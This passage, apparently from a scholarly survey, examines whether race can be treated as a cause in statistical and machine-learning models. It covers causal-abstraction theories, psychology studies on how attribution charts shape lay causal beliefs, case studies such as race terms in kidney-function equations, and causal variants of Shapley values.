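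The method works best when the signals are few. In 2017 academics staged part of a 2016 US presidential debate with the genders reversed and the actors copying the candidates' words and gestures exactly. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, and asked why he smiled so much. This does not settle whether Hillary Clinton suffered from bias against women, because people judge a man's smile differently from a woman's. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and perhaps he should also have stood and spoken differently. Weinberger accepts that a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning when the list of signals has no clear end.

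Weinberger still defends the causal approach, arguing that anti-discrimination law needs it. An employer may legally reject someone out of simple dislike, so a court has to be able to tell dislike from rejection because of race. This is a good reason to want a causal test, though it doesn't show that one is always available. Weinberger also admits that the proposal cannot separate race from class. Anyone who chooses which signals to change has already decided which ones belong to race and which to class.

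Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger's proposal gives up more than this. To avoid the modularity problem, Weinberger must treat every feature that might be part of race, including schooling, wealth and subordination, as only a signal. Race then consists only of appearance and ancestry, which is the thin view, so the proposal gives up the premise that raised the problem.

### Gaps that would remain

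VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, propose an interpretation of race coefficients in which the hypothetical change is to something other than a person's race, such as income. The coefficient for race then describes how much of a racial gap would remain if both groups had the same income distribution.

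In the earlier bank example, the coefficient for race fell from 1.2 missed payments to zero when the bank added unemployment to its model. On VanderWeele and Robinson's reading, this zero means the whole gap would disappear if group A had as little unemployment as everyone else. This can help a government decide whether to act on hiring.

The reading depends on assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor caused both unemployment and missed payments. If poor health caused both, equal employment would not close the gap by the predicted amount. The reading also leaves the rest of the gap unexplained. A remaining gap of 0.5 missed payments could come from landlords, courts or another lender, and it would still appear in a table as the coefficient for race.

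Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such imagined worlds reveal whether a current practice is discriminatory. The modularity problem is also more serious here than in the résumé experiment, because giving all of group A the same employment as other borrowers would be a large social change, and people might well treat the group differently afterwards. VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which race has joint effects through features such as skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. Mossé and colleagues consider this reading very similar to Weinberger's proposal and open to the same objections.

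### Causal abstraction

Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard try to keep both the thick view of race and the claim that race is a cause. They think that the critics and most of the defenders make the same mistake of putting race and its parts into one model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail.

The starting example is an experiment in which a bird learns to peck at anything red. In the low-level model, the exact shade of an object causes the bird to peck or not. In the high-level model, the cause is the object's colour, red or blue. Both descriptions are correct, and neither model contains both colour and shade, so neither violates modularity.

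An alignment, written τ, connects the two models. It is a rule that assigns each low-level value to a high-level one:

τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red

τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

Any two models can have an alignment, so the alignment has to pass a test called causal consistency. A researcher can change the shade in the low-level model and translate the result into high-level terms, or translate the change first and make it in the high-level model. The alignment is causally consistent if both methods always give the same result. Here they do, because replacing crimson with cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does replacing red with blue. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the alignment would fail the test, and "red" would be too crude a description of what makes the bird peck.

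To apply this to race, Mossé and colleagues put appearance, ancestry, name, schooling, work history and other attributes in the low-level model. One alignment maps them to a race, following whichever theory of social construction the researcher accepts. A second alignment keeps only the attributes that appear on a résumé. If both are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

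where the two résumés differ only in the name, and Race₁ and Race₂ are the most common races among people who would have each résumé. The right-hand side is what Bertrand and Mullainathan measured. The equation describes when their result is also an effect of race, even if names are part of race.

### Ambiguous interventions

The equation depends on the consistency assumption, but there are many ways to change the race that a résumé suggests, and they may have different effects. Suppose an employer calls back 10 percent of applicants named Greg who went to Harvard. Changing the name to Jamal lowers this to 7 percent, while changing the university to Howard lowers it to 9 percent. The effect of race is then −3 percentage points when the name is changed and −1 when the university is changed.

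Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, which requires the average effect to be close to almost all the individual effects. An average of −2 points is not very close to either individual effect here. A researcher could still report the average, or give the name more weight, but would have to defend that choice with a view about what matters in discrimination. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not settle such questions, and regard it as a way to make the assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

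A second assumption concerns who the résumés represent. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé that lists schools with mostly white students may describe a very small and unusual group of Black applicants. The comparison may still be worth making if an auditor thinks these applicants deserve the same treatment as their white classmates. But finding no difference would not rule out discrimination against Black applicants from other schools.

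Clothing raises a similar question in studies of gender. Suppose a test sends a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts. Kohler-Hausmann gives this kind of test as an example of a bad one, because norms about dress are part of gender. Mossé and colleagues agree about the norms but think the test could be useful. It compares a man who defies the norms with a woman who follows them, and an auditor might want to know how employers treat such men.

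In *Causal agnosticism about race*, Tolbert (2024) thinks it reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causes. One condition is that each group includes people at every level of the variables a researcher adjusts for. If almost no white families are as poor as the poorest Black families, the researcher has almost nobody to compare those Black families with. According to Mossé and colleagues, Tolbert also doubts that the effects of race are similar enough across situations for race to explain much. They reply that this is largely an empirical question, which they leave open.

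Abstraction answers the formal objection, so a thick constructionist can say without contradiction that race causes worse treatment. But the claim depends on finding an alignment that is consistent enough, and an alignment that works for callbacks in Chicago may not work for mortgages or medical care.

### Race as a constitutive explanation

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020), in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us about Sex and Causes*, suggest that social categories explain in a different way. If Oona's parents do not let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child", the explanation refers to the norms and meanings attached to childhood, not to facts about Oona's body or her exact age.

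In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, an employer fired a man for being gay. The majority of the US Supreme Court found sex discrimination, since a woman attracted to men would have kept the job. The dissenters replied that a woman attracted to women would have lost it too. Both sides imagined changing the employee's sex, but the majority held fixed his attraction to men, while the dissenters held fixed his attraction to people of the same sex. No experiment can show which side was right. That depends on whether norms about whom men and women should love are part of what sex is as a social category, and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination.

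Mossé and colleagues accept much of this but deny that it takes the explanation outside causal models. They find two causal questions in Oona's case. One is whether her parents would let her watch if she were an adult, which involves changing her category. The other is whether they would let her watch if the norms of childhood were different, which involves changing the alignment that defines the category.

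Discrimination can be defined in two ways. A person suffers attribute discrimination if she would have been treated better had her race been different. She suffers norm discrimination if she would have been treated better had race itself been constituted differently, for instance if it had no connection with where people live. A bank that refuses loans in poor districts might pass a test for attribute discrimination but fail one for norm discrimination.

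The reply shows that critics can express their concern in causal terms, but not that they have to. We can explain that a molecule is water because of its atoms without asking what would happen with different atoms, and Dembroff and colleagues could say the same about Oona and childhood. The two sides disagree less in practice than it seems, because both want researchers to state what they think the category consists of before they measure anything.

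### "Race contributed 0.05 to this score"

Suppose the bank's model has a race column, and the software reports that race contributed 0.05 to one borrower's predicted probability of default. If the software used the marginal value function, the number measures the effect of an entry in a form on the model's prediction. That reading is consistent with every position above, but the positions differ on what else "race contributed 0.05" could mean.

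| Position | What the sentence can mean |
|---|---|
| Race is an attribute (Holland) | The entry affected the score. The borrower's race did not cause the score or anything else. |
| Perceived race (Greiner and Rubin) | The entry played the part of a perception, and the model responded to it. How employers or landlords perceived the borrower is a separate matter. |
| A bundle of elements (Sen and Wasow) | One element, the recorded label, contributed 0.05. Others, such as neighbourhood, may have bars of their own. |
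| Signals (Weinberger) | Race affected the score through this one signal, provided that the entry reliably tracks race. |
| Remaining gaps (VanderWeele and Robinson) | Nothing directly. A Shapley value is not the gap that would remain if incomes were equal. |
| Causal abstraction (Mossé and colleagues) | Race itself contributed 0.05 only if other ways of changing race, such as a different postcode or school, would alter the score by about as much. |
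| Constitutive explanation (Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman) | The number leaves out what needs explaining, which is the set of norms and practices that made race useful for predicting default. |

Even under the positions that allow race to be a cause of the score, 0.05 is not the effect of race on whether the borrower repays. The résumé experiment has the same limit, since it measured how employers responded to a name, not how well Jamal or Greg would have done the job.

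## How attributions turn into causal claims about groups

The bank's chart shows only that an entry in the race column moved the model's output by 0.05. Most readers have other questions, such as why people default or what a borrower could do about it, and they can easily mistake an explanation of the model for an answer. Psychologists have tested how readily lay people make this mistake, and researchers come close to making it in several published studies.

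### Advice for Tom

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two online experiments with 364 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants imagined that a friend, Tom, wanted advice on raising his salary, and considered nine factors. Some of these plausibly affect pay, such as an advanced degree. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, and a few are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

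The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The control group read nothing about AI. The second group read that an AI system had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group read the same prediction plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then answered three questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether employees with an office plant also tend to have higher salaries, which measures a belief about prediction, and another was how confident participants were in that answer. The third was whether they would recommend that Tom buy a plant in the hope of earning more, which measures a belief about causes.

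Across all nine factors, people who read the explanations gave the factors higher recommendation ratings than people in either of the other groups did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who read only the AI's prediction did (p = 0.36). Reading only the prediction changed what people expected (p = 0.03) but did not significantly change what they advised (p = 0.74).

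Tešić and Hahn report a small effect (η² = 0.03), with differences between groups accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. The explanations mainly changed what people said about things like haircuts and smart watches. They made no significant difference to advice about degrees or the choice between public and private employers, perhaps because those ratings were already high.

The second experiment used the same materials with 271 new participants and gave half of them a note. For people who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher pay. The explanations again made people who did not get the note more willing to recommend the factors. People who saw the explanations with the note gave lower ratings (p = 0.01), which did not differ significantly from those of people who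 had seen only a prediction.

This is encouraging, but participants read the note on its own page and saw a reminder before they answered. A sentence in the limitations section of a paper is much easier to miss.

None of the nine factors was a social category, and the explanations were counterfactuals, not SHAP values. A similar study of race would have to ask about causes in another way, because the question about advice makes no sense when nobody can advise Tom to change his race. It would also have to distinguish participants who think that employers underpay Black workers from those who think that Black workers are less capable, because both groups believe that race affects pay.

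### Confidence at the job centre

People who use predictions at work may be affected differently, because they already have views about which features matter. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) studied counsellors at a European public employment agency. An algorithm rated each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors at three job centres saw only the rating, while those at three others also saw the six features that contributed most to it according to SHAP. The counsellors could keep or override the rating, and then scored their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

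Wan and colleagues ran a regression on the counsellors' assessments to find which features the counsellors relied on, such as age and receipt of a welfare subsidy. They then compared cases in which the SHAP list included at least four of these features with cases in which it included none. The difference in confidence between the two kinds of case was 0.28 points greater at the centres that displayed SHAP values. When the comparison cases had up to two matching features, the difference was only 0.03 points greater at those centres.

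Another analysis looked at features associated with counsellors raising a person's risk above the algorithm's rating, including non-EU citizenship and a code for Portuguese-speaking African countries. When counsellors raised the rating, seeing at least two of these features in the SHAP list instead of none added about 0.27 points to their confidence. The analysis also counted other features, such as having only a ninth-grade education, so the result does not isolate the effect of nationality. Still, it suggests that an explanation can make people more confident in a judgment that already counts against immigrants.

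The experiment covered only six job centres, and it measured counsellors' confidence in an assessment, not their beliefs about what causes unemployment. Wan and colleagues argue that the confidence and the beliefs are connected because people read "being over 56 contributed to this rating" as a statement about the job market. Their data are consistent with that, but the counsellors might just have felt reassured that the algorithm considered the same things they did.

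### Inherent and structural explanations

A reader who decides that race causes default still has to explain how, and psychological research suggests that many people will start with something about the borrowers. *The inherence heuristic* (Cimpian and Salomon, 2014) proposes that people tend to explain a pattern by the inherent features of the things in it. For example, someone might say that we drink orange juice at breakfast because its fresh smell wakes us up, when the habit owes a lot to an advertising campaign by Californian fruit growers who had too many oranges.

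On this account, people who notice a pattern search their memory for an explanation and use whatever comes to mind fastest, usually a stable feature of the things they are already thinking about, such as the smell of the juice. They then turn that feature into a plausible story. The story rarely includes past events or outside circumstances, because people either don't know about them or find them harder to recall.

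If Cimpian and Salomon are right, an attribution chart could encourage this kind of explanation. The bank's chart shows the words "race" and "default" but nothing about employers who turned borrowers down or landlords who overcharged them.

The tendency seems to start early. *The inherence bias in preschoolers' explanations for achievement differences* replicates earlier findings that preschoolers too often explain differences in school achievement by traits such as intelligence, and overlook factors such as family background.

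But people can also give structural explanations, which refer to institutions, norms and constraints. In *The Development of Structural Thinking About Social Categories*, Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo told 156 children and adults about girls who usually played a game called Yellow-Ball at school. Half learned that the girls' classroom made Yellow-Ball easier to play than the alternative game. The others heard about a classroom without this constraint, which suggested that the girls preferred Yellow-Ball. Older children and adults who knew about the constraint were more likely to think that a girl would switch games if her circumstances changed. Yet both groups were equally willing to say that a girl played Yellow-Ball "because she is a girl".

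Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, in *Structural thinking about social categories*, found the same ambiguity in three studies with 281 participants. One study described the Borunians, a fictional immigrant group whose members hold low-paid jobs. Someone who says that a woman has a low-paid job "because she is an immigrant" might think that immigrants are less able, or that they face barriers other workers don't (a structural explanation). Participants accepted this kind of sentence under both interpretations, but on other questions, those who had a structural explanation were less inclined to treat low pay as part of what defines the group.

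"Race contributed to this prediction" is ambiguous in a similar way. A researcher can write it to refer to the effects of discrimination, and a reader can agree with it because they think the group is lazy. Neither will notice that they disagree unless one of them says how race contributed.

There is some evidence that explicit information helps. In *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities*, children who were told about outside causes of a difference between groups were less likely to attribute it to the people themselves. According to the paper, structural explanations can also support stereotypes. For example, someone might accept that poor schools explain a group's test results and still expect every member of the group to do badly. *Thinking Structurally* suggests that people more readily accept concrete barriers as explanations, such as a university's former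 ban on women, than diffuse ones, such as an unwelcoming workplace. If so, discrimination that works through many small decisions will be especially hard to explain in a note under a chart.

Researchers disagree about how strongly people tend towards inherent explanations. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children about a made-up group using general statements of the form "Boys like blue". Children aged four and five tended to infer that the group's members had learned their characteristics from other people. Older children chose biological or social explanations depending on whether the characteristics sounded biological or cultural.

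None of this psychological work tested explanations of AI predictions. It gives reason to expect that readers of an attribution chart will often think of inherent traits first, but it does not estimate how many will.

### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Medicine has a long-running example of people turning a number in a predictive formula into a claim about bodies. Kidneys filter waste from the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast they do it. To measure GFR directly, doctors infuse a chemical and track how quickly it leaves the body in urine. This is impractical for routine care, so they usually estimate GFR from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in a blood sample. A high level usually means the kidneys are filtering slowly.

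Two widely used equations, MDRD and CKD-EPI, estimated kidney function from creatinine, age, sex and race. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the race term raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2 percent in MDRD and 15.9 percent in CKD-EPI.

Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and CKD-EPI gives the white patient an estimate of 55. For the Black patient, the equation would give

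55 × 1.159 ≈ 64

An estimate below 60 can lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, so only the white patient would meet that threshold.

The race term had a statistical basis. In the American studies behind the equations, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle and therefore produce more creatinine. But *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation* notes that body composition does not fully explain the difference.

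Neither equation included a measure of muscle mass. The race term therefore reflected whatever caused the difference in creatinine, just as hearing loss reflected the effect of foundry dust in the insurer's model. The data supported a claim about average creatinine levels among certain groups of American patients. The muscle explanation turned this into a claim about Black bodies in general, which doctors then applied to every patient recorded as Black.

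According to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, GFR estimates based on a blood protein called cystatin C do not depend on race. This suggests that the race term reflected something about creatinine rather than a difference in how well Black people's kidneys work.

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that removing the race term from the CKD-EPI equation would raise the share of Black American adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8 to 10.4 percent, or about 981,000 more people. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* recounts that critics also worried about drug doses and access to transplants, and asked how the equation should treat patients who identify as multiracial.

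In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which considered 26 ways of estimating GFR. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that in 2021 the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new version of CKD-EPI without race. The equation's developers had refitted it, changing the weights on age, sex and creatinine, because simply deleting the race term would have led to larger underestimates of GFR in Black adults.

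Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, disagrees with the change and argues that the old equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. By Williams's figures, the new equation would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Williams is defending the race term as a predictor, and that defence could be correct even if the muscle explanation were false.

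### Type 2 diabetes in the All of Us programme

*Explainable machine learning for health disparities* (Kambara, Chukka and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to racial differences in health, using records from All of Us, a large US research programme of volunteers. Among 198,950 people, 31.7 percent of Black participants had type 2 diabetes, compared with 27.6 percent of Hispanic and 20.7 percent of white participants.

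The researchers trained a random forest and two other tree-based models, LightGBM and XGBoost, to predict who had diabetes. The 22 inputs included age, waist size, blood tests, income and education, but not race. Accuracy ranged from 80 to 83 percent. They then averaged the SHAP values within each racial or ethnic group. They focused on the random forest because its SHAP values are in units of probability, although it could use only the 44,056 people with complete records.

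These are some of the average SHAP values from the random forest, in percentage points, with each group's average predicted risk:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.2 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| Education | −0.7 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Waist size | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| Haemoglobin | −0.4 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Predicted risk | 29.9 | 41.5 | 38.7 |

The gap in predicted risk between Black and white participants was 11.6 points. Income accounted for 3.8 of those points, because its average attribution was +2.6 for Black participants and −1.2 for white participants. Waist size accounted for another 3.1 points and education for 2.2. For the gap between Hispanic and white participants, the largest contributors were income, education and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood.

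This description of the model is useful because it shows that a model can reproduce most of the racial gap without using race, and that much of the difference in its predictions comes from income and education. A reader looking for a biological explanation of the gap would find these two social factors near the top of the list.

The paper often goes further, saying that these factors "best explain" the higher prevalence of diabetes and that income, education and high haemoglobin may be protective. Calling a factor protective normally means that it lowers the risk of disease, so a reader could conclude that raising Black participants' incomes to the white average would close 3.8 points of the gap. The analysis does not show this. Illness can also reduce people's earnings, and both income and diabetes may depend on things the model left out, such as childhood poverty.

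Haemoglobin is an even clearer case. Diabetes can damage the kidneys, which can lower haemoglobin, so low haemoglobin may be partly a result of the disease. Kambara and colleagues left out blood glucose for this reason, since doctors use it to diagnose diabetes, but they kept haemoglobin and described it as possibly protective.

If poverty makes it harder to buy healthy food or find time to exercise, income affects diabetes partly through waist size, and SHAP attributes at least part of that indirect effect to waist size. A reader who sees "waist size" as a leading explanation of the Black–white gap could easily blame Black people's habits for what is partly an effect of low income.

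Kambara and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values may reflect correlations instead of causes, that their analysis may have omitted relevant variables, and that SHAP assumes the inputs are independent. They also note that All of Us participants are older and better educated than the US population. These are the right warnings, but they come after a discussion that repeatedly refers to how much each factor contributes to the risk of diabetes. A reader who skips the limitations would take the findings as causal.

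### Caste and women's work in India

The wording in an older study makes a claim about change over time as well as causes. In *Working Women and Caste in India*, Joshi and Joshi (2019) used data on 81,816 women aged 21 to 49 from a 2015–16 national survey to predict whether women had a job. About 43 percent of women from the scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, the official names for India's most disadvantaged groups, were working, compared with 24 percent of women from the general castes.

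Belonging to a disadvantaged caste raised the predicted chance of working. According to Joshi and Joshi, many Indian families have regarded women's work outside the home as a mark of low status, so poor women took manual jobs out of necessity while upper-caste women stayed at home. A reader who didn't know this might take the result as a sign of advantage or of a stronger work ethic.

The researchers trained three separate LightGBM models with sixteen inputs to predict whether a woman worked at all, whether she had a blue-collar job, and whether she had a white-collar job. In the model for any work, membership of a scheduled caste or tribe was the sixth most important input, after state, household wealth, age, education and number of young children. The SHAP values for caste or tribe membership were larger on average for older women than for younger women.

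Joshi and Joshi conclude from this that caste is "now a less important determinant of work for the younger generation". "Determinant" suggests a cause and "now" suggests a change, but the analysis supports neither.

A single survey cannot separate the effect of a woman's generation from that of her stage of life. A 25-year-old in the survey was born later than a 45-year-old, but she was also more likely to have small children. Perhaps caste has always made less difference to whether mothers of small children work. To find out, researchers would need to compare 25-year-olds in 2015 with 25-year-olds in an earlier survey.

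Education complicates the causal claim. India reserves university places and government jobs for disadvantaged castes. If caste increasingly affects work through schooling, the model's attributions could shift from caste to years of education even if caste mattered as much as before.

The models also predicted poorly. The model that predicted whether a woman did any work was correct for about 67 percent of the women in the test data, while guessing that none of them worked would have been correct for about 66 percent. Accuracy is not the best measure here, and the researchers tuned the models for the F1 score, which gives more weight to finding the women who do work. On that measure, the white-collar model scored 0.51 on its training data but 0.31 on new data. Joshi and Joshi acknowledge that it overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the training data.

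This matters because they also rely on the white-collar model for another main finding, that younger women from disadvantaged castes are moving into white-collar jobs. Caste ranked fourteenth of the sixteen inputs in that model.

Joshi and Joshi say in an appendix that their models are not guaranteed to be causal, and they are more cautious about SHAP in general in a later addendum. Yet they present the method as a cheap way to monitor the effects of India's caste quotas. To know what the quotas achieved, a government would need to estimate what work women would have done without them. The SHAP values describe only predictions for women who grew up with the quotas.

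### Faces and accuracy

Some researchers have treated accurate prediction itself as evidence for a biological theory about a group. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) compares this work to physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, which once helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation.

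The best-known example is a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who trained a model to tell from dating-style photographs whether people were gay. It correctly classified 81 percent of the men and 71 percent of the women. In a preprint, the researchers said this strongly supported the theory that hormones in the womb affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Later work found that the model could have relied on glasses, make-up, facial hair and the angle of the photograph, which people choose and which are not evidence about hormones.

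A study of disability made a more basic mistake. Kabir and colleagues collected photographs of faces from the web and reported 89.5 percent accuracy in sorting them into four classes, one of them "autism". Andrews and colleagues observe that everyone in the paper's sample images for autism appears to have a chromosomal disorder such as Down syndrome. The model may have learned to recognise those disorders, in which case its accuracy is no evidence about autistic people's faces.

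Andrews and colleagues accept that a model which predicts accurately on new photographs has found a pattern. But they argue that many causes could have produced the pattern, including how people collected and labelled the photographs, and that high accuracy cannot show which ones did. Attributions have the same limit, because even a perfect account of which features a model uses would not explain why those features are associated with the label.

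### When a forecast is enough

Andrews and colleagues also claim more broadly that "acting on model outputs is *de facto* causal interpretation". On this view, a hospital or bank that uses a prediction has taken a position on causes, even if its staff say the prediction reflects only correlation.

One of their examples supports this well. A woman having a heart attack arrives at hospital with nausea, sweating and pain in her jaw and back. An AI system trained mostly on men's symptoms and doctors' past diagnoses suggests anxiety, and her doctors send her home with a sedative. A sedative makes sense only if anxiety is causing her symptoms, so the doctors have acted on a belief about causes.

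*Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for finding women who might benefit from PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The researchers used the records of 1,458 women with a new HIV diagnosis and 33,155 without one, mainly in Florida. Race and ethnicity ranked among the model's twenty most important features.

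For a woman with features x, the expected benefit of taking PrEP is roughly

benefit(x) = P(HIV | x) × e

where P(HIV | x) is her risk without the medicine and e is the share of infections that the medicine prevents. If her risk is 3 percent and e is 0.9, PrEP would prevent about 2.7 infections for every 100 women like her. The value of e is causal, but it comes from clinical trials of the medicine. The model only has to supply the risk, and a clinic can use that without knowing why race helps to predict it.

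Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinic with 1,000 patients. If the clinic advises the 200 women with the highest predicted risk, it will reach 34 who would otherwise be diagnosed with HIV within a year. If it advises only the top 50, it will reach 18. These figures are too optimistic, because HIV was more common in the study's sample than in the population, but the example shows how a forecast can guide a decision without any theory about race.

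The same model would be a poor guide to reducing the risk. Its leading features included neighbourhood income inequality, housing costs and the share of local people with HIV who receive care. A county that wants to lower infections by subsidising rent needs to know P(HIV | do(lower rent)), which the model does not estimate. Liu and colleagues say that their predictors are not necessarily causes, and recommend causal methods for choosing interventions. The high rank of race also does not show that Black women take more sexual risks. The records did not include condom use or number of partners, and race could have been a proxy for how common untreated HIV is where a woman lives.

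Andrews and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong, but ranking people by risk is not always safe. The ranking can go wrong when the old records already reflect the help that a hospital is deciding whether to give. Suppose nurses check patients with learning disabilities every hour, because these patients may not report pain. Few of them become seriously ill without anyone noticing, so a model trained on the hospital's records gives them a low risk. To decide who should get hourly checks, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk without them. If it uses this model instead, it will withdraw the checks that kept the risk low.

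Lending falls between these cases. Andrews and colleagues argue that a bank that rejects Black applicants on a model's advice treats something about the applicants as the reason they would not repay, and ignores that it may have set them different repayment rates in the past. The bank needs only a correct forecast to avoid a loss. But if Black borrowers defaulted more often because the bank charged them more, the forecast is correct only at the higher price. If the bank charged them the same as everyone else, they might repay just as often.

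## Attribution methods that use a causal graph

Ordinary Shapley values use no information about causes, so by themselves they can't show whether Black borrowers would repay as often as everyone else at the same interest rate. Since 2019, researchers have developed four kinds of Shapley value that use causal information. Each requires the analyst to supply at least part of a causal graph.

In the income-scoring lender example, the attributions depend heavily on that graph. The lender's model, f = 0.2 + 0.5M, uses the applicant's income, M, but not their group, A. For the applicant with A = 1 and M = 0, the attributions must add up to −0.3.

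### Asymmetric Shapley values

An ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which inputs can be added. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst choose the weights:

φᵢ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) × [ v(i and everything before it) − v(everything before i) ]

The weights w(π) add up to 1, and v is the conditional value function. What Frye and colleagues call the distal approach gives weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects, and the proximate approach only to the reverse orders.

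If group (A) affects income (M), the distal approach adds A first. The average score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when A becomes known, then to 0.2 when M becomes known, so A receives −0.10 and M receives −0.20. The proximate approach adds M first, and M receives the full −0.30, which leaves A with 0.

Frye and colleagues tried the distal approach on US census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help predict income. It ranked first partly because the researchers chose to put it near the front of the order.

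They tested two invented sets of college admissions for unfairness, using a version of the proximate approach. In the first, the college admitted 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men at the college also recommended other men, and the data did not record these recommendations. With department placed before gender, gender had a value of zero in the first set but not in the second.

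The test worked as intended, but it assumes that department choice is a fair reason for the gap. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard department choice as part of what sex is, so they would not accept that the test cleared the first college.

### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps all the orders and changes the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This is the model's average output if someone set the inputs in S to the applicant's values and those changes affected the other inputs through the graph. The marginal version also has a causal reading, but it concerns changing entries on a form, which leaves the other entries unchanged. When the graph is used, changing a person's group can also change their income.

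If group affects income, v(A) is 0.4, the average score in group A = 1. Adding A first lowers the average by 0.1 and adding it second changes nothing, so A receives −0.05 and M receives −0.25.

Now suppose that group has no effect on income, and that the region where people grew up affects both. Setting A to 1 would then leave incomes unchanged, so v(A) is 0.5. A receives 0 and M receives −0.30. Only the graph has changed, not the model, the applicant or the data.

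Heskes and colleagues work through four such graphs for a model that ignores one of its two inputs. Applied to the lender, their results give these attributions for A:

| Assumed relationship | Asymmetric (distal) | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects income | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| A hidden cause affects both | −0.05 | 0 |
| Income affects the recorded group | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | −0.05 | −0.05 |

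Evidence from Hungary that hardship can change how people identify makes the third row more plausible. In the second row, the asymmetric version still gives A some credit because it uses the graph only to order the inputs. When neither input comes first, it uses the ordinary conditional calculation, which cannot distinguish a hidden cause from mutual influence.

Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect contributions. The direct part is the change in output when A takes the applicant's value and the distribution of the other inputs stays the same. The indirect part comes from changes in that distribution. For this applicant, the direct part is 0 and the indirect part is −0.05. Reporting both would prevent a reader from concluding that the model itself penalises group A.

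The researchers illustrated the method with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. One day in October and one in December 2012 had almost the same temperature, about 13 degrees, and similar predicted rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed them partly to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. Nobody disputes that seasons affect temperature, but people often disagree about how race and income are related.

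Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can depend on the order an analyst declares for the inputs, even if the first input has no effect on the second. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two unrelated yes-or-no inputs differ, and 0 when they match. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼. If an analyst declares that the first input comes before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½. An analyst could therefore give race a value of 0 in such a model by putting it first.

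Few analysts know the complete graph. Heskes and colleagues require only a rough order: the analyst sorts the inputs into groups and states which groups come earlier. The analyst must also state whether the inputs within each group are associated because of a hidden cause or because they affect one another. The *shapr* software offers both asymmetric and causal values, but users have to supply this information, such as whether a hidden cause links race and income, because the software can't infer it.

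### Shapley Flow

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, assign credit to the arrows in the graph instead of the inputs. They object that asymmetric Shapley values can give all the credit to a root cause. They also object that causal Shapley values divide credit between a cause and its effects, so an input can look less important merely because the graph includes something it affects.

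The method compares the person with a reference case. Every part of the graph starts with the reference values. The algorithm then follows each path from a starting point to the model's output, passing on the person's actual values one arrow at a time. When a path reaches the output, every arrow along it receives credit for the resulting change in the output. The algorithm repeats this for different orderings of the paths and averages the results.

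For the lender, let U stand for everything besides group that affects income, and write

M = 0.8 − 0.4A + U

U averages zero, and for this applicant it is −0.4. Compared with the average applicant, the arrows receive:

- Group → income: −0.10
- Everything else → income: −0.20
- Income → score: −0.30
- Group → score: 0

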